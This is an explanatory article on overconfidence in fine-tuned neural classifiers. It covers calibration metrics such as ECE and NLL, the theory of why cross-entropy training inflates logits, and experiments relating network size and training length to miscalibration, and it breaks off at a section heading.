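# Overconfidence in fine-tuned neural classifiers and what in their training causes it

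## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes and assigns a probability to each answer. It is overconfident when the average probability it assigns to its answers is higher than the share of them that are right. For example, a network that assigns an average probability of 95% and gets 80% of its answers right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If it assigned an average of 70% with the same accuracy, it would be underconfident.

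Forecasters were concerned with calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match how often events occur, long before machine learning researchers were. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major metrics for measuring it and cites a remark that the research is three-quarters of a century old. Neural networks were considered fairly well calibrated until Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old design with a newer one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Researchers have since attributed this overconfidence to larger networks, training that continues after the network has fitted its data,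 weak weight decay and normalization. These explanations are not settled, and Lane points to evidence that some recent image models are among the best calibrated.

A classifier's probabilities matter wherever somebody acts on them. A diagnostic system can pass low-confidence cases to a doctor, which helps only if its confidence is low on the doubtful cases. Developers can also use a small model's probabilities as training labels for a larger one, so an inflated probability becomes a wrong training target.

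### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

A classifier that sorts news articles into sport, politics and business might give one article the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 66.5% for sport, 24.5% for politics and 9.0% for business. The classifier predicts sport, the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 66.5%.

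Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the softmax probabilities to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The answer is still sport, but the confidence has gone up by 20 points. If a network doubles its logits on every input, its accuracy stays the same. Anything in training that keeps scaling up the logits can therefore cause overconfidence that accuracy doesn't detect.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

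A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level of confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for 55%, 99% and every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, since a single answer is either right or wrong. For example, ten answers given with 70% confidence are perfectly calibrated as a group if seven of them are right.

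The probability in this definition depends on the source of the data. A classifier may be calibrated on test data from the same source as its training data (in-domain) but badly overconfident on data from another source (out-of-domain), so any claim of good calibration must include the name of the test set.

The definition also covers only the top class. Lane distinguishes it from two stricter notions. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right together. Most published figures concern only the top class, which is enough for deciding whether to trust an answer but not for a soft label, a training target that consists of the whole list.

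A reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. With accuracy on the vertical axis, an overconfident classifier falls below the diagonal because its accuracy is lower than its confidence. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) mistakenly reverses these directions in its text. Accuracy reveals little about calibration. In an example from the same survey, two models reach 83.8% and 83.4% accuracy on a two-class task, but the one trained with a modified loss is clearly better calibrated.

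### Expected calibration error, worked by hand

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set cannot show the accuracy at each exact value. Guo and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins of equal width, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence in each, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

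$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, accₘ is the fraction of those that are correct, and confₘ is their mean confidence. Suppose a ten-class classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins as follows.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
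|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 10 | 30% | 4 | 40% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 33–67% | 30 | 55% | 15 | 50% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 67–100% | 60 | 95% | 51 | 85% | 10 | 6.0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 8.5%, most of which comes from the top bin. This is typical because modern image classifiers make most of their predictions with high confidence, so a published ECE mainly reflects the gap between confidence and accuracy on those predictions.

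The example also shows that ECE and overconfidence are different quantities. The classifier's mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 76.5% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 6.5 points. ECE is larger because the lowest bin is underconfident (30% confidence, 40% accuracy), and the absolute value in the formula adds that bin's gap to the others instead of subtracting it. Because ECE has no sign, a paper that reports only ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. To find out, the reader needs the reliability diagram or the model's mean confidence and accuracy.

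With one bin instead of three, the same 100 predictions would have an ECE of 6.5%. ECE depends on the choice of bins and the size of the test set, so small differences between papers mean little. Wide bins hide errors because gaps of opposite sign cancel inside them. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error. Small samples bias it upward. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with realistic confidence values and measured its ECE on 200 examples at a time, in the customary 15 bins. The measured ECE was systematically well above zero. In another of their simulations, which used a squared-error version of the metric, detecting a true miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 only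 a miscalibration above 10% showed up reliably.

### Calibration is not discrimination

Another useful property of confidence is discrimination, which means being higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula in this form. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

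A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and vice versa. Lane describes a classifier for a dataset in which 60% of the examples belong to one class. It ignores the input and always predicts that class with 60% confidence. It is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But because every answer has the same confidence, every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence therefore can't be used to pick out the cases that need a second look.

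Conversely, a classifier can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones and still be badly overconfident, as in this example adapted from *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). A classifier is right on 70% of its inputs, and it gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 98.5% would never accept a mistake. But its mean confidence is 98.7% against an accuracy of 70%, and since all the predictions fall in one bin, its ECE is 28.7%.

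Filtering and ranking need good discrimination, while calibration matters when the confidence value itself goes into a calculation, as it does in a soft label. The remedies differ too, because rescaling the confidences without changing their order can repair calibration but cannot change AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) counts temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number after training, as this kind of rescaling. That is exactly true with two classes but only roughly true with three or more, because confidence then depends on all the logits and changing the divisor can reverse the order of two examples.

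### Negative log-likelihood and proper scoring

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, averaged over examples. When each example has a single correct label, it equals cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. If the article above is about sport, its loss is 0.41 with the logits 2, 1 and 0, and 0.14 with the doubled logits. If it is about politics, the losses are 1.41 and 2.14. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss when the prediction is right and raises it when the prediction is wrong, and the loss has no upper limit. An example whose true class was given a probability of 0.01% has a loss of 9.2.

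NLL is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define such a rule as one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities she actually holds. The rule is strictly proper if no other statement does equally well, and the logarithmic score, which is NLL with the sign reversed, meets this stricter condition. A small calculation makes it concrete. Let an event have a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who states *q* has the expected NLL

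$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is 0.69 at *q* = 50%, 0.61 at 70% and 0.76 at 90%. The minimum lies exactly at 70%.

Some other scores lack this property. If the reward were the probability given to whatever happens, the expected reward, 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), would be highest at *q* = 100%, so the rule would reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery reject the corresponding score for continuous quantities on the same grounds. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. It gives every *q* above 50% the same score, so it neither rewards nor discourages overconfidence.

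A classifier that cannot tell cases apart can still have an ECE of zero, but its NLL will be higher than that of a calibrated classifier that can. For example, a two-class classifier that always predicts the same class with 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time, has an NLL of 0.67. One that always has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an NLL of 0.33, though ECE is zero for both. Because NLL depends on both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, a lower NLL may come from an improvement in either.

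Minimising the expected NLL over everything the data source could produce should give a network calibrated probabilities. But training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples, each with one label, and a network that can fit all of those labels gets its lowest loss by pushing the probability of each example's label towards 100%.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the terms of training

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that lower the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Pretraining is an initial round of training on a large general dataset. For a language model, this usually means predicting missing or next words in a large amount of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on a smaller labelled dataset for a particular task, often after replacing its last layer with a new one that outputs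 a logit for each class.

In an early case, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, on 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species. Its ECE on test photographs was 9.19%. Another pretrained network, fine-tuned to recognise 196 types of car, had an ECE of 4.3%. Pretraining did not by itself guarantee calibration, and the error varied considerably with the task.

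Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small matrix product added to some of them. This saves memory, and only a small fraction of the model's parameters can change to fit the new labels.

Weight decay either pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each training step or adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. In simple settings, the two methods have much the same effect. Normalization rescales the signals that pass between layers to keep them in a standard range. Batch normalization, common in image networks, computes the mean and spread used for rescaling from a group of training examples. Layer normalization computes them from each example separately and is usual in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

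## Theory: why minimising cross-entropy can inflate confidence

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, yet many networks trained to minimise it are overconfident. Two reasons are that training uses a finite sample instead of the whole data source, and that it searches only among the functions a particular model can compute. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that logistic regression is not always well calibrated, contrary to the common belief that it is by default because it optimises cross-entropy directly. The paper cites the scikit-learn user guide as an example of this belief.

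### The gradient and where it vanishes

Gradient descent, the standard training method, chooses each step by computing how the loss changes with each weight. The calculation starts at the logits. If an example has logits *z*ₖ and its label is class *c*, its cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -z_c + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

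where *p*ₖ is the softmax probability of class *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The news article with logits 2, 1 and 0 had a probability of 66.5% for sport. If its label is sport, the gradients are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. A descent step therefore raises the sport logit and lowers the other two, and the push on the sport logit is as large as the probability that sport still lacks.

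The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. Suppose a training set contained the same article ten times, labelled sport seven times and politics three times. The average gradient on the sport logit would be *p* − 0.7, where *p* is the predicted probability of that class, and training would settle at 70%, which is the calibrated answer. But most training sets contain each input once, with one label. The gradient on the labelled class's logit is then *p* − 1, which is negative for any finite logits, so training never reaches a point where the gradient is zero.

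Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss can fall in only one way. It depends on the logits only through the gaps between the labelled class and the others:

$$L = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-(z_c - z_k)}\Bigr)$$

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, all of these gaps are positive, so scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every example at once. The network can do this just by scaling up the weights of its last layer. Any further fall in the training loss has to come from wider gaps, which means higher confidence on the training examples.

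### A two-class example

Consider a two-class model that gives every input the same logit margin *s*, meaning that the logit of the class it predicts exceeds the other by *s*. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) on every input. Suppose it is right on all of its training examples and on 90% of test examples. The training NLL is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which falls for ever as *s* grows. On the test set, the 10% of examples that the model gets wrong each have a loss of ln(1 + eˢ), which is *s* more than the loss on a right answer, so the average is

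$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{test}} = \ln(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.1\,s$$

The logarithm shrinks as *s* grows, while 0.1*s* grows without limit. Their sum is lowest where 1/(1 + eˢ) = 0.1, which gives *s* = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The confidence is then 90%, equal to the test accuracy.

| Margin *s* | Confidence | Test accuracy | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.20 | 90.0% | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
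| 3 | 95.3% | 90% | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90% | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90% | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

Between *s* = 2.20 and *s* = 5, the training loss falls by about 0.1 and the test loss rises by almost 0.2. The gap between confidence and accuracy levels off just below 10 points, because confidence can't exceed 100%, but test NLL keeps rising by about 0.1 for each unit of margin. Late in training, test NLL can therefore rise a lot while ECE hardly increases.

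The example leaves out two things that weaken the effect. Real networks tend to have smaller margins on the inputs they get wrong, so those errors add less to the loss than they do in the example. Accuracy on new data may also keep improving while the margin grows, as it often does in the experiments on NLL overfitting.

### Weights that grow with the logarithm of time

The example doesn't show whether the margin grows without limit, or how fast. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered both questions for logistic regression, a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the input's features, **w**·**x**. Logistic regression corresponds to a network with a single neuron and no activation function (*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, 2022). Soudry and colleagues assume that the training data are linearly separable,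 so that at least one weight vector classifies all of them correctly, that there is no penalty on the weights, and that gradient descent takes small steps of fixed size.

Under these assumptions the loss has no minimum at any finite weight vector. Along any vector that separates the data, each training example contributes a negative amount to the gradient, so the gradient can't be zero. But gradient descent with small enough steps must drive the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if the margins, and therefore the length of the weight vector, go to infinity.

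The speed follows from how the gradient shrinks. An example with a large margin *s* contributes a gradient of about e⁻ˢ, so the margin grows at a rate proportional to e⁻ˢ, and the solution of that equation is a logarithm. The exact result is

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where *t* is the number of steps and **ŵ** is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder **ρ** stays bounded for almost all datasets. If the margin in the two-class example were exactly ln *t*, it would pass 2.20 at step 9, reach 5 at step 148 and reach 10 only at step 22,026. Most of the inflation would come early, and longer training would add to it ever more slowly.

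Soudry and colleagues focused mainly on the direction of the weights, because it alone determines which class a linear model predicts. The weights approach the maximum-margin direction even more slowly than the loss approaches zero, so the error rate on new data can improve long after the training error has reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes late training as growth in the norm with a slow rotation of the direction. During this time the test loss rises, and if the maximum-margin vector misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln *t*.

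They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained without regularization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last weight layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They advise using validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training, arguing that the model isn't getting worse and only its weights are getting larger. That is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but not for someone who uses the probabilities, for instance as soft labels, because those are getting worse.

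Separability is less restrictive than it sounds. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that training data are linearly separable with high probability when the features far outnumber the examples. A developer who freezes a pretrained network and trains only a new last layer on a small labelled dataset may well be in this position, and then the theorem applies directly if she uses plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, led the weights in a different direction in Soudry and colleagues' experiments. But any optimiser that drives the loss towards zero has to enlarge the weights, because the loss is above zero at every finite weight vector.

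### Overconfidence with the right model and plenty of data

When labels are noisy and examples are plentiful, no line separates the training data, and logistic regression has a finite solution. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that overconfidence persists even then. They studied a case that should be ideal for calibration, in which the labels come from a logistic model, so the fitted model has the right form. The inputs have *d* independent Gaussian features, there are *n* training examples with *n* much larger than *d*, and the fit has no penalty on the weights.

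In the limit where *n* and *d* grow together with *d*/*n* fixed and small, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%. At confidence *p*, the gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly *C*ₚ·*d*/*n*, with *C*ₚ positive. With ten times as much data, the gap shrinks to about a tenth but stays positive. In the classical limit, where *d* stays fixed while *n* grows, the gap at a given confidence level is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

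The cause is estimation error in the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the true weight vector has length 2 and that the fitted one has length 2.2 and points 18 degrees away from it. Inputs that the fitted model scores at 90% have a fitted logit of 2.20. Their true logits average only 1.90, because the fitted vector is too long and partly points in an irrelevant direction, and they vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.62. A logit of 1.90 corresponds to a probability of 87%. The variation lowers the average probability further, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so inputs with a below-average logit lose more probability than those with an above-average logit gain. The true accuracy on these inputs is about 85%.

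Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the predicted curves almost exactly, and the gap was wider with fewer examples. Bai and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 features each, and found that it was overconfident. When they drew artificial labels from the fitted classifier and trained again, so that the model form was certain to be right, the overconfidence was worse. It therefore can't be explained by a mismatch between the model form and the true labels. But the classifier has 15,360 weights, more than half the number of examples, so this test is further from the abundant-data case than the simulations are.

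Whether the model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of the curve that converts logits to probabilities. Any symmetric curve that bends downwards for all positive logits, as the logistic curve does, gives overconfidence at every level. Bai and colleagues constructed a curve that bends upwards at first and got underconfidence from it, but only for confidences between 50% and 51%. Overconfidence is thus the normal outcome of an unpenalised fit in this setting. It shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*, so the theorem would account for only a small gap in a model with a hundred examples per parameter. The theorem does not directly apply to a network with more parameters than examples.

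### Penalties on the weights and the number of parameters

A penalty on large weights gives the loss a finite minimum even on separable data. In the two-class example, let *s* be the length of the weights and add (λ/2)*s*² to the training loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Training then stops where 1/(1 + eˢ) = λ*s*. With λ = 0.01, this happens at *s* = 3.36 and a confidence of 96.6%, still too high for a test accuracy of 90%. With λ = 0.1, it happens at *s* = 1.63 and a confidence of 83.7%, which is too low. Confidence matches test accuracy at λ = 0.046. A developer has to find this value with held-out examples, because it depends on test accuracy, which can't be determined from the training data.

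The penalty can be chosen to minimise either the loss or the error rate on held-out examples, and the two criteria may give different penalties. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, worked out the consequences for a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier would have an error rate of about 33%. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they could change the number of parameters without changing the number of input features. Their main comparison used two training examples per input feature and varied the number of parameters per example.

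With almost no penalty, the model was overconfident throughout. The problem was worst at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training label, and answers given with 75% confidence were right only half the time. Beyond the threshold, calibration improved as the number of parameters increased, so more capacity does not always mean more overconfidence. Clarté and colleagues argue that the link Bai and colleagues found between *d* and overconfidence could be due to either the number of parameters or the dimension of the data, since the two are equal in a linear model.

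Tuning the penalty to minimise the error rate gave the best accuracy but consistently overconfident predictions. Tuning it to minimise the loss gave better calibration and slightly more errors, and the model went from overconfident to underconfident as the number of parameters grew. This trade-off arises because one penalty controls both the direction and the length of the last layer's weights. The error rate depends only on their direction, while calibration also depends on their length. Temperature scaling avoids the trade-off by setting the length separately. When Clarté and colleagues tuned the penalty for the error rate and then applied temperature scaling, the calibration error fell to around 0.1% without reducing accuracy.

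### When a proper loss does yield calibration

All of these results concern models that are simple enough to solve. Błasiok and colleagues asked what a model of any kind must satisfy to be calibrated, and their answer is a condition on the loss. Suppose somebody takes a finished two-class model and adjusts its logit by a function of the logit alone, for instance by shrinking large logits. The adjustment may change the logit by at most 4, and it must be smooth, in the sense that its slope never exceeds 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected loss that any such adjustment can achieve. It is small exactly when the model is close to calibrated:

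$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}$$

Here smCE is a version of the smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with smooth weighting functions of the model's output. It is the largest average that the error (the label, 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability) can have when multiplied by a slowly varying function of the logit with values between −1 and 1.

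In the two-class example at *s* = 5, the smooth calibration error is 0.093, the same as the gap between confidence and accuracy. The best smooth adjustment shrinks the margin to 2.20 and lowers the test loss from 0.507 to 0.325. This reduction of 0.182 satisfies the inequality, which allows anything from 0.017 to 0.373. Because that range is so wide, the condition is more useful for showing that a model is nearly calibrated than for estimating how badly calibrated it is.

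The theorem also explains why logistic regression can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half of the cases belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Points between −1 and 1 are equally likely to belong to either class, and outside that range the class is certain. The best logistic fit has a slope of about 1.45. At the point 1, it assigns class 1 a probability of 81%, whereas the true probability is 50% just to the left and 100% just to the right. Its mean confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 75%. Flattening the logits near zero and steepening them further out would lower the loss, but in logistic regression the logits must be a linear function of the input.

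Deep networks can represent such adjustments with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore conjecture that training exploits any simple adjustment that would lower the loss, so a well-trained deep network should end up calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this idea to language models before fine-tuning. They give the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it answers correctly 60% of the time. If each question had only two possible answers, lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the expected loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. They note that calibration has been proved equivalent to the absence of such easy gains, but that the claim that training leaves none behind is an informal assumption.

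This argument is consistent with the overconfidence described in earlier sections because it concerns the expected loss on new data, which training does not minimise directly. Błasiok and colleagues set generalization aside and analyse training on the full data distribution. That is a reasonable approximation for a language model that reads each text about once, but a poor one for an image classifier trained repeatedly on a small dataset until it fits every label. Fine-tuning for many epochs on a few thousand labelled examples should therefore be closer to the image classifier case, even if the pretrained model was initially calibrated.

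Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, proved a finite-sample bound on the smooth calibration error of two-class models trained with a squared penalty on the weights. The bound on the error on new data is the sum of three terms. The first depends on the strength of the penalty and on how far the optimiser is from the minimum, the second measures how flexible the class of models is, and the third shrinks as the sample grows. A weaker penalty reduces the first term but increases the second, because it allows larger weights and so a more flexible class. The sharpest version of the bound requires that smoothly adjusting a model in the class always gives another model in the class. Among the kernel methods they examined, which are linear models on a fixed and usually very large set of features, only one with a single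 input variable met this requirement. They proved a weaker bound for the others.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

A separate result covers inputs unlike anything in the training set. Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive signals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Matthias Hein and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove that almost any input, if scaled up far enough, receives a confidence close to 100%. As an input moves away from the origin along a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance, and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two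 classes have the same linear function in a region. Dividing the logits by a constant only delays the approach to 100%. Lane cites later work that calls such piecewise linear functions a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data. However, the theorem has little to do with ordinary test examples, and it doesn't apply directly to transformers that classify text. Their inputs are sequences from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up, and layer normalization rescales the signals inside the network.

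### What linear and idealised models leave open

Soudry and colleagues' theorem and Clarté and colleagues' model both assume that the features are fixed and only one layer learns. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to deep networks, but only where training changes a single layer and every ReLU eventually stops switching between on and off. Full fine-tuning changes the features while the logits grow. If the new features separate the classes better on unseen data, accuracy may rise as fast as confidence, but neither result can be used to calculate which rises faster.

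The theorem also describes the growth of the weights only in the limit of endless training. A typical fine-tuning run lasts a few epochs and starts from pretrained weights, often with a new last layer, so the size of the final logits depends on the step size, the starting point and the number of steps. None of these affects the limiting direction in the theorem if the step size is small enough. In logistic regression, longer weight vectors always mean larger logits, but in a deep network they need not, because doubling the weights that feed into a batch-normalized layer leaves the layer's output unchanged.

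The theoretical results differ most on how capacity affects overconfidence. For a linear model, overconfidence grows with the number of parameters per example. With random features, it peaks at the interpolation threshold and then declines. Neither result shows which parameters to count in a fine-tuned network, where a low-rank adapter may train a small fraction of the weights on top of features that the pretrained model learned from far more data. If only the trained weights count, adapters should be less prone to overconfidence than full fine-tuning. But an adapter that can still fit every training label is trained with the same gradient, *p* − 1, which favours larger logits.

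## Controlled experiments on network size and training length

Theoretical predictions about network size conflict, and they come from models that don't learn their own features as deep networks do. A more direct test is to train deep networks from scratch, changing one factor at a time, and measure their calibration on held-out data.

Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks, which were small by later standards, typically produce well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues cited this result in 2017 but found poor calibration in larger networks. They also used newer training methods and different data, often with many more classes, so comparing the two papers can't show that network size causes poor calibration.

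### Deeper and wider networks

To isolate the effect of network size, Guo and colleagues trained two series of residual networks (ResNets) on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The first series varied the number of layers and kept 64 convolutional filters in each, where a filter detects one small pattern anywhere in the image. The second series kept 14 layers and varied the number of filters per layer, called the network's width. In both series, larger networks made fewer errors on test images but had a substantially higher ECE. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

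Guo and colleagues attribute the trend to how closely larger networks fit the training data. After fitting the labels, a larger network can reduce the training loss further, which raises its confidence. But they write that they "cannot claim causality". With the same training schedule, a larger network usually fits the training set more completely, so the higher ECE could come from size itself or from the lower training loss, which a smaller network might also reach with more epochs. Their plots of test error and ECE against size don't separate these explanations. An experimenter could do so by stopping networks of different sizes at the same training loss.

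Their best-known comparison is even less controlled. On CIFAR-100, the 5-layer LeNet-5 had an ECE of 4.85% and the 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%, but the two differ in much more than depth, since LeNet-5 has neither residual connections nor batch normalization. On CIFAR-10, the same two designs had ECEs of 3.02% and 4.6%, a gap of less than 2 points, compared with almost 12 on CIFAR-100.

One reason is that confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE of a network that is overconfident at every confidence level can't exceed its error rate. On an easy dataset, where the error rate is low, even a network that is always nearly certain has a low ECE.

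Results on other datasets also show that depth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large calibration error. A 3-layer text network trained on 9,034 news articles to sort them into 20 categories had an ECE of 8.02%. A 152-layer ResNet trained on 598,388 photographed house numbers from SVHN had an ECE of only 0.44%. The ResNet's low error rate of 1.98% limited how large its ECE could be, and Guo and colleagues consider the ratio of ECE to error comparable to that on other datasets. But its ECE was about 22% of its error rate, compared with 47% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (an ECE of 12.67% and an error rate of about 27%). SVHN's abundant training data may explain some of the difference, as Bai and colleagues' theorem for linear models would suggest.

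A later comparison further weakens the link between size and overconfidence. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained four architectures on CIFAR-100 with the same 350-epoch schedule. They measured ECE using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Network | Test accuracy | ECE (equal-count bins) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 17.5% |
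| ResNet-110 | 77.3% | 19.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5% | 21.0% |
| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 79.3% | 15.3% |

Wide-ResNet-26-10, which has 26 layers and ten times the standard width, was the most accurate of the four and had the lowest calibration error. This shows that a wider network isn't always more overconfident, even when the training schedule is the same. It doesn't refute the trend that Guo and colleagues found when they varied width alone, because the four designs differ in several respects.

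### Test loss that rises while test error falls

Changes within a single training run are easier to interpret because the architecture stays the same. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, trained with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers at each training step. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, by ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. Test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped sharply at epoch 250. For the rest of training, test NLL rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

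During NLL overfitting, the network became better at classifying new images but assigned worse probabilities to them. Its ECE after training was 12.67%. Guo and colleagues conclude that large networks with little regularization overfit, but that this harms their probabilities and not their error rate.

Each corrected mistake should lower the loss. If the loss rises while the number of mistakes falls, either the remaining mistakes must add more loss or the correct answers must have become less confident. The average loss doesn't show which happened.

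### Where the extra loss comes from

Mukhoti and colleagues distinguished them by computing the loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. On the training images, NLL broadly fell throughout for both groups. On the test images, average NLL and ECE both rose markedly after epoch 150. The misclassified test images caused the whole rise in NLL, because NLL on the correctly classified ones kept falling.

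They also tracked the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. Entropy fell during training for both right and wrong answers, so the network was becoming more confident even when it was wrong.

The finished network gave more than 99% confidence to 95.9% of the 10,000 test images, and 96.7% of those answers were right. About 315 of its roughly 495 errors therefore had more than 99% confidence. In a few selected examples, the network classified a car as a truck with 99.99% confidence, the same confidence it gave to four images it classified correctly.

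These figures also imply that at least 85% of the network's test NLL of 0.41 came from the 5% of images it got wrong. A correct prediction with more than 99% confidence has a loss of at most about 0.01. Correct predictions with lower confidence make up about 2.3% of the images, and each has a loss of at most 2.3, because the top class out of ten always has a probability of at least 10%. Correct predictions therefore contribute at most about 0.06 to the test NLL. The average loss on the misclassified images is at least 7, which corresponds to a probability below 0.1% for the true class.

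When such a network misclassifies an example, it usually gives the true class a probability near zero, so its output as a soft label gives almost no more information than a hard label would.

### Growth of the weights

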